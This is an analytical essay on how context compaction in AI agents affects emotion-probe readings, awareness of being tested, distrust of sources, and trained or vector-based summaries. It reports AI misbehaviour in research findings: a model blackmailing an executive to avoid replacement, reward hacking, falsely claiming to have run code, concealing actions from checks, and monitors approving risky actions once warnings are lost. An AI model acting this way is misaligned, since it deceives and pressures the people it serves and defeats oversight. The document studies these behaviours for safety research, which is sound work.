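The same pattern appeared in a test of blackmail, where Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

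In the coding tasks, when the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked methodical and showed no sign of emotion. A summary of such a transcript may not mention distress, even if the model represented a good deal of it while working. A summary could also overstate distress, since a few exclamations can stay in the record long after the readings have dropped.

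### Emotion readings follow the text

A person may stay irritable for hours after a bad morning. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude and found no evidence of persistent neural activity that holds the emotional state of the Assistant, the character the model has learned to play in conversations. The emotion vectors instead represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text or to what the model is about to write.

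The "desperate" reading changed quickly in the blackmail test. It first rose while Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so it reflected the executive's desperation. It rose again as Claude considered its own position and decided on blackmail. The reading returned to normal without any compaction when Claude went back to writing ordinary emails.

The model can still behave consistently over a session because later tokens can attend to the earlier ones where it represented the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that biological brains have no equivalent of this mechanism. It makes an emotion's continuity within a session depend on the key-value cache and the text it was computed from, both of which compaction replaces.

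In one experiment, an earlier phrase affected the readings on later, identical words. A user writes that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The user then describes plans for a big anniversary party and asks what to do, in the same words in both versions. In the early layers, the readings on the shared words hardly differ. In the late layers, the "happy" reading stays higher in the "good" version. The difference is largest at the start of the shared words, stays small through the details of the party, and becomes large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply.

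Emotion readings at that colon are a good guide to the readings in the reply. Across eight prompts where a suitable reply would express different emotions from the user's, readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation ending the user's message.

Suppose a harness compacted the conversation about the marriage by keeping the sentence about the party word for word and deleting the one before it. The model would then process the party sentence without "hard" or "good", so the two versions would be identical and produce the same readings. If the summary said that the couple had been struggling, some of the difference in readings would probably return.

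Compaction could change an emotion-like state by removing text that doesn't sound emotional. In another version of the Tylenol prompt, the user says they feel great and have no more pain after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In the late layers, the "terrified" reading is higher for the larger dose, even though the rest of the wording is the same. A summary could keep the cheerful words and drop the number, leaving nothing in the context that would lead the model to represent danger.

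### Reset, return or shift

No published study appears to have measured emotion vectors just before and after a compaction. But existing experiments support some predictions, because the model's activations depend only on its weights and input.

Take the reading for one emotion at the last token before the agent responds. Let r₁ be this reading with the full history and r₂ the reading with the compacted context. Let r₀ be the reading when the context contains only the system prompt and the task. The share of the old elevation that is present after the compaction is

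K = (r₂ − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

If the compaction removes everything that evoked the emotion, the state should reset, with K near 0. The reading would fall to a default set by the weights and the task, which may not be neutral. Anthropic found that training the base model into an assistant made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to represent "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective", and less likely to represent "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Compaction would not change these tendencies.

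If the summary describes the same predicament, K could be close to 1 at the agent's first response. This would be a return, because the old activations would be gone and the model would have computed similar ones from the new text. An unsolved task can also bring the state back later. An agent might resume with a low reading, then run the tests, see them fail, and show the same rise as before. To tell these two kinds of return apart, a researcher would need a reading before the agent receives any new tool results.

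A shift happens when the summary's tone or framing evokes a different state than the history did. K could exceed 1 if the summary makes a routine problem sound like an emergency, or fall below 0 if the summary is more cheerful than the task alone. K could also stay near 1 for desperation while the reading for guilt or anger changes, so measuring one vector would not detect every shift. Even brief framing can affect such readings. In welfare interviews with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that introducing the questions as coming from its model welfare team raised the readings for joy and tranquility and lowered those for sadness and fear.

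The compaction method should influence which of these happens. Pi's summary format, with its headings for progress and next steps, would tend to produce a neutral tone while still recording failures. Clearing old tool results removes the error messages but leaves the agent's own comments about them. Transparent-compact-pi would keep any exclamations in the agent's visible prose, but not those in its reasoning.

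In one of Anthropic's examples, the "desperate" vector activated deep into a coding session when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. If a harness displays how much room is left in the context, the same thing could happen as the window fills. Compaction would then remove the cause by making room, so a drop in the vector's activation would be partly a response to better circumstances and only partly a result of lost history. A limit on the total tokens for the task would work differently, since compaction doesn't restore tokens the agent has already used.

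### A thought experiment with two summaries

Suppose an agent has made five attempts at the impossible summing task. Its fastest correct version takes 40 milliseconds, and the limit is 10. It has not yet thought of cheating when the harness compacts the session. Two copies of the session then continue, each from a different summary. The numbers and predicted readings here are hypothetical.

The neutral summary reads: "Five correct versions tested. The fastest takes 40 ms; the limit is 10 ms. Next step: reduce the running time." The distressed one reads: "Five attempts, and every single one has failed. Even the fastest takes 40 ms, hopelessly over the 10 ms limit. The running time has to come down." Both give the number of attempts, the best time, the limit and the next step.

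| Point in the session | Full history | Neutral summary | Distressed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response after the boundary | High | Moderate | High |
| After a sixth version fails | High | Moderate to high | High |
| After a shortcut passes the tests | Low | Low | Low |

The neutral summary probably would not produce a full reset, because it states that five versions were too slow. If it left that out, the agent's reading would start about as low as on a first attempt. The task would still be impossible, so each new failure would raise the reading again. In a session with several compactions, the reading would rise between them and fall at each one.

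Steering experiments suggest that the distressed summary would lead to more reward hacking, but they don't show how much more. The researchers added the "desperate" vector directly to the activations, and a few words in a summary might have a much weaker effect. The words could also influence behaviour regardless of the emotion reading, because an agent that reads "hopelessly over" may conclude that an honest solution is impossible, which could make a shortcut more attractive.

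After the first few steps, the readings would be hard to interpret. If the agent with the distressed summary cheated sooner, its tests would pass sooner and its "desperate" reading would fall, while the agent with the neutral summary was still failing its tests without cheating. Someone who compared the two sessions an hour later could wrongly conclude that the distressed summary had calmed the agent.

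Losing the history could also make an agent's situation worse. In the Pi session described earlier, compaction removed the agent's answers to doubts it had already settled, and the doubts came back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that responses in which the model was very uncertain and repeatedly reversed its answer were three to five times more likely to express distress. This correlation comes from training, where difficult tasks could easily cause both, but it is some reason to expect an agent that has lost its answers to show more distress than it did with the full history.

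### What system cards report about long tasks

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, includes readings from emotion probes, some of which follow the model through an extended attempt at a task. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) summarises these results. In tasks where the model kept failing, the "desperate" reading was high while the model had no way forward and dropped when it found one, even if that was a reward hack.

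In one of these tasks, the model had to prove something that could not be proved. The reading rose during its real attempts and fell when it settled on the trivial approach of setting the free variables to zero. It spiked briefly when the model doubted that this would work. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

If compaction happens near the end of such a task, a summariser working from the model's last messages might record the proof as finished. The new context would then evoke satisfaction without any trace of the earlier doubts. The early failures, which were a warning about the proof, would be missing from both the text and the readings.

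For the September 2026 card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured affect in real use by having an automated tool grade the text. In a sample of about 20,000 sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool rated 92.6 percent neutral, 6.6 percent positive and about 0.7 percent negative. Every negative session involved task failure. Among ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, 1.5 percent were negative, mostly because of task failure.

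These figures measure expressed affect, which could differ from the probe readings for reasons the steering results show. An agent whose reasoning sounds composed would count as neutral even if its "desperate" reading were high. The figures also don't measure how often a session became more or less negative after a compaction. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seems to have changed little in this area. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the card's welfare assessment.

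### Storing affect outside the model

Springdrift, a system for running long-lived agents, stores affect scores outside the model and shows them to the model at every cycle. Because the scores are part of the record, a harness can reinsert them after a compaction, as it would a pinned rule.

Storing an emotion score guarantees only that the description survives compaction. A model that reads that its frustration score is high might represent frustration at those tokens, behave more cautiously, or do nothing different. The score could also become outdated. If the failing tests have since passed but the score has not been updated, the model would keep reading a report of frustration that the rest of its context no longer supports. In Anthropic's coding example, which used emotion vectors alone, the reading fell as soon as the tests passed.

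An experimenter could change only such a score in otherwise identical contexts, then compare the emotion readings and the agent's actions. This would check whether the score does more than pass on a label.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris argues that the emotion vectors may not represent emotions. The model might instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, how severe the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from stories about desperation would pick up part of the model's representation of running out of options. In Peiris's terms, the emotion vectors would be a projection of a richer structure onto axes that researchers chose. They would not capture anything in that structure at right angles to all 171 of them.

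The evidence from Mythos Preview partly supports this. In tests, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more frequent, and negative ones made the model pause and reason. The vectors for "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, had similar effects. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. The satisfaction that accompanied the wrong proof also fits this account, because the model was presenting its work as finished.

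Other parts of the argument are weaker. Steering towards desperation increased cheating without producing visibly desperate text, which Peiris takes as evidence that desperation was not the cause. But a cause of behaviour does not have to appear in the model's wording. Peiris also writes that desperation steering "changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome". Anthropic reported nearly the reverse, that cheating increased and in some cases the tone stayed the same. The situational account is also very flexible, since almost any change in a reading can be described as a change in the situation. Peiris makes the same complaint about explaining each kind of misbehaviour by a different emotion.

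For compaction, both accounts predict that readings can reset, return or shift with the new text. They differ on what in a summary would affect behaviour. If representations of emotion drive reward hacking, a distressed tone could increase it even when the facts are the same. If the situation drives it, tone should matter little, and reward hacking should depend on whether the summary mentions a possible shortcut, mentions that the tests are monitored, or makes the honest options look exhausted. Researchers could test this by writing several summaries of one saved session, varying the tone and the facts separately. The two summaries in the thought experiment vary only the tone, though "hopelessly" also suggests that the honest options have run out.

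*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the emotion label by comparing Anthropic's findings with what scientists know about emotions in biological systems. Claude's representations are consistent and discrete, while the neural signatures of human emotions vary. The vectors also change the model's output without the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that defines an emotion in an animal.

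This objection affects what a reset would mean, but not the measured results, since steering changes behaviour whatever the vectors are called. In an animal, an emotion involves the whole system, and resetting it would change how the animal decides and what it pursues. If the objection is right, a fall in Claude's "desperate" reading at a compaction boundary might mean only that the next few sentences are less likely to sound like a desperate character.

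Peiris's most practical concern is that the emotion probes might miss some behaviour. In two episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, it worked around a permission and used code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. Anthropic studied both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active. Peiris notes that the card does not report emotion readings for either episode, and proposes taking them. If they were flat, an agent could keep or lose a plan to hide something during a compaction with no change in its emotion readings.

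## Whether suspicion and awareness of being tested reset

An agent can suspect that its whole situation is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It can also suspect that a particular file, source or instruction is unreliable. Either suspicion can be present in the activations without appearing in the text.

In one example of the second kind, the unreliable source was the model itself. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes a chat in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model had no way to run code, but wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively". At that point, a tool that translates activations into words produced "never actually ran it in the session". A summariser working from the text alone could easily report that v2 had won.

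### How Anthropic measured unspoken test awareness

The April card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, calls evaluation awareness verbalised if the model's response or reasoning mentions being in an evaluation, and latent if the model's activations suggest that awareness. Unverbalised awareness is latent awareness that neither the response nor the reasoning mentions.

The researchers used automated audits, which put the model through simulated scenarios, to look for awareness of being tested. They first removed transcripts where the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then applied an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in ordinary language, to the colon after "Assistant", where activations also predict the emotional tone of the reply. A grader checked the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested.

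Of the audited turns, 83.0 percent showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4 percent were ambiguous and 7.6 percent showed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page about the card, reports that awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5 percent of turns, only in the text in 0.8 percent, and in both in 0.3 percent, so someone reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of the aware turns.

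In one scenario, a credit union customer wanted to add a beneficiary and hinted at suicide. The model gently offered crisis-line details, and its reasoning treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, but the verbaliser's description included "AI safety test scenario".

In 465 Claude Code transcripts from Anthropic's internal use, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed latent awareness of being tested, and the model never stated it. This suggests that the verbaliser doesn't detect such awareness indiscriminately, though ordinary coding is also less dramatic than the audits. The researchers also built a probe from the difference in average activations between prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test. Its readings were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's, so the 7.6 percent figure depends heavily on the measurement method.

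The same methods picked up unspoken thoughts about grading during training. The model had to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, then defined an unused variable, No_macro_used=True. The verbaliser described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The variable would still be in the script after a compaction, and the agent might later believe it.

### What happened when researchers suppressed it

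The researchers derived three vectors by subtracting activations on matched prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognised a test with agents that didn't, the second monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third agents that behaved differently when unobserved with agents that didn't. They steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from each vector, about as strongly as they could while keeping its output normal. As controls, they used vectors from unrelated pairs, such as sentences about a train arriving or leaving.

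Suppressing the three vectors made the model less likely to mention being tested and moderately increased its misbehavior. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Compliance with harmful system prompts and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

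These results suggest that the agent would become somewhat more willing to help with misuse if compaction completely erased its awareness of being tested. The comparison is loose because two of the vectors are more about being watched than about being tested, and because steering continues throughout a response, while a suspicion lost during compaction can return.

### Results for newer models

For the September card, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, a tool that also turns activations into text. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model, which kept directing them to a therapist and to other people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the readouts included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's written reasoning included a brief mention that the scenario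 might be a role-play.

In other transcripts, the model internally treated the environment as fake but still took an unauthorised action. The investigator mostly read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so these findings don't show how common these behaviours are.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the November card for Mythos 5.2 reports that 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. A score of 6 requires readouts that connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The 7.6 percent for Mythos Preview is a share of individual turns and doesn't require any effect on behaviour, so comparing it with the 43 percent can't show a trend. cheema objects that the card barely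 estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

### What compaction could do to a suspicion of being tested

No published study appears to have measured either kind of suspicion just before and after a compaction. The nearest experiment comes from *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Removing test-aware reasoning from an agent's context increased its covert behaviour, while inserting such reasoning from another transcript decreased it. Both effects were partial, and the speaker suggests that deleting the visible reasoning may leave latent awareness in place.

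Removing old reasoning at a boundary is a similar edit, so it matters whether the agent stated its suspicion in its visible prose or in its reasoning. Fortune (2025) quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". A method that keeps the agent's visible prose would keep that sentence. Meta's Muse Spark named its evaluators in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving), according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. A summariser could copy that remark only if the harness passed it the old reasoning.

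If the model never stated its suspicion, the summariser has no sentence about it to copy. But if the working model writes the summary in its own running context, the suspicion could still affect the wording, for example by making it write "the scenario" instead of "the task". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that activations can influence what a model writes about testing. Steering Olmo3 and Qwen3 models towards a test-awareness direction made them mention testing more, though the amount varied between models. It is unknown whether a suspicion that arises without steering affects a summary.

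After compaction, an agent can also recover a suspicion from the record of its actions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A summary could omit the recognition but keep the decryption commands, and the agent could easily work out from them that it was in a test.

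The evidence that first raised the suspicion may also survive compaction. In one audit of Mythos Preview, the system prompt cast the model as ShadowCart, a shopping assistant on a darknet market. Compaction normally keeps the system prompt, so the agent would read the same cue with the same activations. Evidence from a tool result is easier to lose, though the agent may find it again by opening the same file. In the months-long conversation, the suspicion could have come from the pattern of the user's messages, which a short summary might not reproduce.

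Compaction could even increase suspicion. As an idealisation, suppose that a model combines evidence by Bayes' rule:

odds of a test = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × …,

where each r is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is in a test than in real use. Let the prior odds be 1 to 9. A fictional company and a conveniently exposed password each have r = 3, and a long, messy work history has r = 1/3.

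| Evidence in the context | Probability of a test |
|---|---|
| Both cues and the messy history | 25% |
| One cue and the messy history | 10% |
| Both cues, without the messy history | 50% |

These numbers are invented, and a model may not reason this way. But a tidy summary removes much of the clutter that makes a session look real.

A summary could also present a suspicion as fact, as summaries often do with open hypotheses. If the agent had wondered whether a server was simulated and then read in the summary that it was, it might take a destructive action on a real server. Losing the suspicion entirely would be safer in that case.

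### How a warning about a source disappears

An agent often comes to distrust a source by comparing it with another. Suppose an agent reads in a wiki that a deployment script is safe to run twice, then finds a newer log in which the second run deleted data. If the summary keeps the wiki's claim but drops the log, the agent loses its reason for doubt, and rereading the wiki won't restore it because the page doesn't look suspicious by itself.

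In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested the effect of losing such a warning. Models acting as safety monitors decided whether to approve 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. One version of the accompanying note included a planning agent's claim that the action was authorised and marked the claim as unverified. Another stated only that the action was authorised.

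| Monitor | Approved, claim marked unverified | Approved, bare claim | Approved, claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the warning, the first four treated the claim almost as if someone had verified it. Mistral-7B ignored the warning, so preserving a doubt helps only if the model acts on it. The warning also made some monitors too cautious. Llama approved 40 percent of harmless requests with the warning, down from 70 percent without it.

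Hu then checked whether ordinary compression removes the warning. Five summarisers lost it in 10 to 13 percent of their outputs, and five small open models that wrote short memory notes lost it in 36 to 90 percent. In a chain of a summariser, a memory writer and a monitor, approval of risky actions reached 57 to 81 percent, compared with 0 to 5 percent with the warning intact. A better summariser raised the survival rate of the warning's wording from 59 to 98 percent, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48 percent of risky actions. The warning may need to stay attached to the claim. One output in the audit put it in a separate sentence: "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

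These handoffs were much shorter than an agent's history, and the doubt in them was explicitly labelled. If an agent had worked out its own doubt without writing it down, a summariser would have less to preserve.

Compaction also easily drops ordinary hedges. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 55 percent of memory entries from conversational hearsay lost their indication of how well supported the claim was, compared with 7 percent from business email. Its starting hypothesis is that a compressor treats words like "reportedly" as phrasing and a labelled field as content. *FACTWASH* (2026) points out that checking a summary for false statements won't catch the loss, because the claim still matches its source.

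Keeping the name of the source may not preserve suspicion either. In an access-control task, *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gave agents a stored memory that falsely described a user called Alice as an administrator. The agents granted her access about equally often whether the memory was a bare assertion, named a source or cited a forged authority. Their decisions depended instead on how confident the wording sounded. An agent that reads "according to the wiki, the script is safe" might therefore trust the claim, even if it doubted the wiki before compaction.

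Compaction can lose the evidence behind a doubt because the importance of that evidence may become clear only later. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared compaction methods with random deletion at the same length. Methods that selected sentences for the current question did no detectably better than random deletion on later questions. In the deployment example, an agent fixing a typo has little reason to keep the log, but it will need the log when someone asks to run the script again. Yao's team tested sentence selection, so a summariser told to record doubts might do better.

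An agent's distrust of an instruction can also depend on where the instruction appears in its context. An agent may ignore a command in a web page because it came from a tool result and not from the user. If a summary lists that command among the remaining steps, it no longer shows where the command came from. Other summaries introduce a similar error when they include permissions the user never gave.

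### Whether a compaction notice could be a cue

The notice that introduces a summary is new text at the boundary, and could affect both kinds of suspicion. Even one sentence can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which reports tentative work done over a couple of days, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a test environment stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

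That line openly announced a test, whereas a compaction notice only reports that the history is shorter. In the Bayesian picture, a notice should leave suspicion unchanged if it is equally common in tests and real use. Evaluation frameworks such as Inspect also compact context, so the notice alone needn't suggest a test or real use, but its wording might. For example, Codex attributes the summary to "another language model", which an agent could read as a sign of a test or as a routine handoff.

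The effect on distrust of sources is easier to predict. According to Yang and colleagues, Codex's notice also includes instructions to build on the earlier work and "avoid duplicating work", which may discourage the agent from rechecking a doubtful claim. Under the guidance in transparent-compact-pi, the agent should instead treat its earlier statements as claims to check. Woolford and Suzuki argue that a summary's new voice can change how cautious an agent should be, but their experiments measured whether the agent kept its plan, not whether it distrusted its sources.

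A fork test could separate these effects. The experimenter would give copies of one session the same summary with different notices, one of which would be a neutral sentence of the same length as the others. They would read a test-awareness probe at each copy's first response, before any new tool result, and later give each copy a chance to rely on a source it had doubted.

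## Trained summaries, stored vectors and sealed items

The experiments so far used a fixed summariser. A developer can also train a model to write summaries that suit its own later work, carry vectors across the compaction boundary instead of text, or use a service that returns the compacted history in encrypted form. These options change what reaches the agent and who else can read it.

### Training a model through its own compactions

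In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make the tokens of the better attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same task. It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If an agent writes a good summary and then fails because of a typo, training makes both the summary and the typo less likely.

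Jiang and colleagues designed RECAP to give summaries credit of their own, based on how much the agent's behaviour changes after the compaction. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a window of 32,000 tokens, eight attempts per task and up to three compactions per attempt. Training on one compaction works like this:

1. The agent reaches its limit and writes a summary, which shortens its context from c to c̃ as described earlier.
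2. The agent continues from c̃ until the next compaction or the end of the task.
3. The training program runs the same continuation through the model again, but after the old context c. The agent takes no new actions.
4. The program compares the two probabilities of each token and assigns credit.

For a token aⱼ in the continuation, the comparison is

dⱼ = log π(aⱼ | c̃, sⱼ) − log π(aⱼ | c, sⱼ),

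where sⱼ is everything between the boundary and that token. The average of dⱼ over the continuation estimates the distortion D, which is the average of the per-token divergences defined earlier. Training maximises

J = E[R] − λ E[D],

where R is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ sets the weight of the distortion.

Every token in a summary gets the same extra advantage, which is −D minus the average −D for other attempts at the same task. Each token in the continuation gets its own extra advantage, proportional to −dⱼ. Suppose the agent has already read a file that the summary doesn't mention, and it starts to read the file again. If that choice has probability 0.6 after the summary and 0.02 after the full history, then d = log(0.6/0.02), or about 3.4. This lowers the summary's advantage and also makes the model less likely to reread the file in that situation.

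The second effect is a little strange, because nothing in the agent's context indicates that it has read the file. Training can't supply that information, but it can build habits into the model's weights that are right on average, such as not rereading files after a compaction. After this kind of training, similar behaviour before and after a compaction is weaker evidence that the summary preserved the reason for it.

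| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified | Summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% | – |
| Task reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% | 1,146 / 966 |
| Task reward and credit for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% | 1,788 / 917 |
| Task reward and credit for continuations | 60.3% | 47.1% | 468 / 557 |
| RECAP (all three) | 62.8% | 51.1% | 709 / 1,003 |
| Task reward only, 128,000-token window, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% | – |

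On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research over a fixed set of documents, RECAP nearly matched a model trained and tested with a window four times as large. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is less certain. RECAP achieved it with λ = 0.03, the value that did best on a separate set of tasks, while three larger values gave scores between 46.3 and 49.8 percent. Each score is an average over four evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if the model were trained again.

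Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, make the comparison in the other direction. Their agent writes a summary but keeps working from the full history for three more actions. The harness then puts the summary in place of the old history and keeps the three actions after it, word for word. If σ stands for those actions, the summary's reward is

R = log π(σ | c̃) − log π(σ | c),

with the log-probabilities averaged over tokens. RECAP penalises a summary that leads the agent to do things it would not have done with its history. SuffiCE penalises one that makes the agent's real next steps seem unlikely. A summary could get a perfect score by copying the history, so Xue and colleagues add a penalty that starts at 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 1,024.

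Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.1 on SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, when trained with SuffiCE, and 81.5 when trained on the task reward alone. Keeping only the last turn, with no summary, gave 81.2, so the model had learned little about summarising from the task reward alone. The tasks were short, with about one compaction for every two attempts. SuffiCE's lead was larger in attempts with at least two compactions, where it scored 70.6 and training on the task reward alone scored 62.4.

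Both methods can fail to penalize a summary for leaving out a rule. SuffiCE checks only three actions, and RECAP stops at the next compaction. If a ban on using the internet doesn't come up in that span, leaving it out changes few probabilities and barely lowers the summary's reward. The task reward covers the whole attempt, but it only helps if the grader detects violations. Xue and colleagues recommend pairing their method with safety constraints that compaction can't remove. By contrast, if a suspicion changes the agent's next few actions, a summary that conveyed it, even indirectly, would earn a higher reward. Neither paper includes a test for this.

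### Whether trained summaries stay readable

Neither reward depends on whether a person can understand the summary. Both methods also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so training could in principle produce a shorthand that people can't read. There is no sign of one in the published evidence after 150 training steps.

Xue and colleagues identified three-word sequences from the deleted history that the agent reused in later actions, and counted how many appeared in the summary. On SciWorld, Qwen2.5-7B's summaries contained 28.6 percent of these sequences before training, 8.8 percent after training on the task reward alone, and 76.9 percent after training with SuffiCE. The summaries averaged 68, 60 and 157 tokens respectively. Those from the model trained on the task reward alone would be less useful to a human reader, mainly because they contained less of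 what the agent used later.

The paper prints one trained summary in full, from Qwen3-4B. The agent has picked up a pea plant and must put it in a green box in the kitchen. The summary is in ordinary English, under the five headings the prompt asks for. The model made a familiar mistake when it wrote "I must ensure that the pea plant is indeed a living thing" under "Pitfalls", although it had listed finding a living thing as done under "Progress".

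Counting shared word sequences measures copying, which is only part of readability. Xue and colleagues converted summaries into vectors that represent their meaning, and SuffiCE's summaries formed a separate cluster from the untrained model's, so training had changed more than the length. A summary could read well and still affect the model through wording choices that mean nothing to a person. Researchers could check for this by having another model paraphrase the summary, leaving names, numbers and commands intact, and seeing whether the distortion rises.

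Readable summaries can also have bad contents. As described earlier, OpenAI found summaries from reinforcement learning that contained instructions for the agent to hide failures. Monitors could flag these instructions because they were in plain words.

### Carrying vectors instead of text

Gist tokens, introduced in 2023, were an early way of compressing a prompt into vectors. The developer adds a few special tokens after the prompt and trains the model with later tokens blocked from attending to the prompt. Information from the prompt can then reach those later tokens only through the keys and values of the gist tokens. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (Haq, 2026) describes two related designs. The Recurrent Memory Transformer passes memory tokens from one segment of text to the next, and AutoCompressors turn earlier segments into vectors that replace ordinary token embeddings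 at the model's input.

Vectors have an advantage in training because the training program can calculate how a slight change in each of a vector's numbers would have affected later results. It can't do this for a word that a model samples, which is why RECAP and SuffiCE need rewards to train summaries.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, used this to train a memory of fixed size. (They are a separate team from those behind *Lost in Context Compaction* and *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*) Their agent is a small transformer that learns to play simple games, and it is not a language model. It keeps its last few steps in a buffer that holds up to 32, and everything older in a summary of four vectors with 256 numbers each. When the buffer is full, four learned queries attend to the old summary and the buffer. Their outputs W, after a linear map P, become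 the new summary:

Z_new = P(W).

The agent then clears the buffer and carries only the summary across the boundary. At 4 bytes per number, the summary takes 4 KiB, which is close to the roughly 6 KiB of information in the 3,000-token text summary considered earlier.

In one game, the agent sees 104 cards from four categories and has to report how many cards of a given category have appeared. In another, the agent repeatedly has to find a hidden key and then a door in a dark room. Linear readouts trained on the summaries from 64 games and tested on 256 others recovered all four card counts almost perfectly. They also recovered the key's row and column well, and the door's position less well.

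The researchers also changed the summaries to test whether the agent used them. Clearing the summary at every boundary removed its benefit in all four games. When they swapped in another game's summary, the agent's next attempt went first to that game's key location far more often than with its own summary. In the card game, the agent answered with the other game's counts until the next rewrite.

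In a variant of the method, the agent added each new output to the old summary instead of overwriting it:

Z_new = Z_old + P(W).

The two versions did about equally well on tasks of the length used in training. The researchers then ran both on repeated attempts at one maze for 4,000 steps, eight times the training length. The overwriting version reached 25.0 goals in the first 500 steps and 26.6 in the last 500, while the additive version fell from 20.8 to 5.0. The additive version's summaries had drifted steadily in one direction, until the first and last were anti-correlated and the summaries were tens of times as large as the overwriting version's. When the researchers wiped its memory before each attempt, it still reached 21.2 goals at the end, so something in the carried summary caused the decline, though they did not establish that it was the drift.

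If the vectors drift like this, growing and changing direction, a linear probe's score can be wrong even when the information is still there. Wang and colleagues trained and tested each readout at a single boundary (the eighth, for the key's position), but a run of 4,000 steps has more than a hundred. The overwriting version's summaries stayed similar in size and direction throughout a maze, so a readout might well work at other boundaries, but they didn't test this.

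Outdated information remained a problem despite overwriting. When the key and door moved during a run, the agent found the new door in 34 percent of later layouts, compared with 72 percent for a version with no summary. The researchers suggest that knowledge of the old layout biased the search, but they could not identify which part of the summary was responsible. If the summary were text, a person could look for the old location in it.

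Results with language models are more limited so far. Haq gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, a state of 64 numbers to carry clues about which of several hidden codes was correct. With 16 possible codes, it was 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate than a model that could read every clue. With 32 codes, it was 20.9 points less accurate, and it lost unrepeated clues when a session ran longer than those in training. In a preliminary reading comprehension test, the answers depended only weakly on what the state had taken from the passage.

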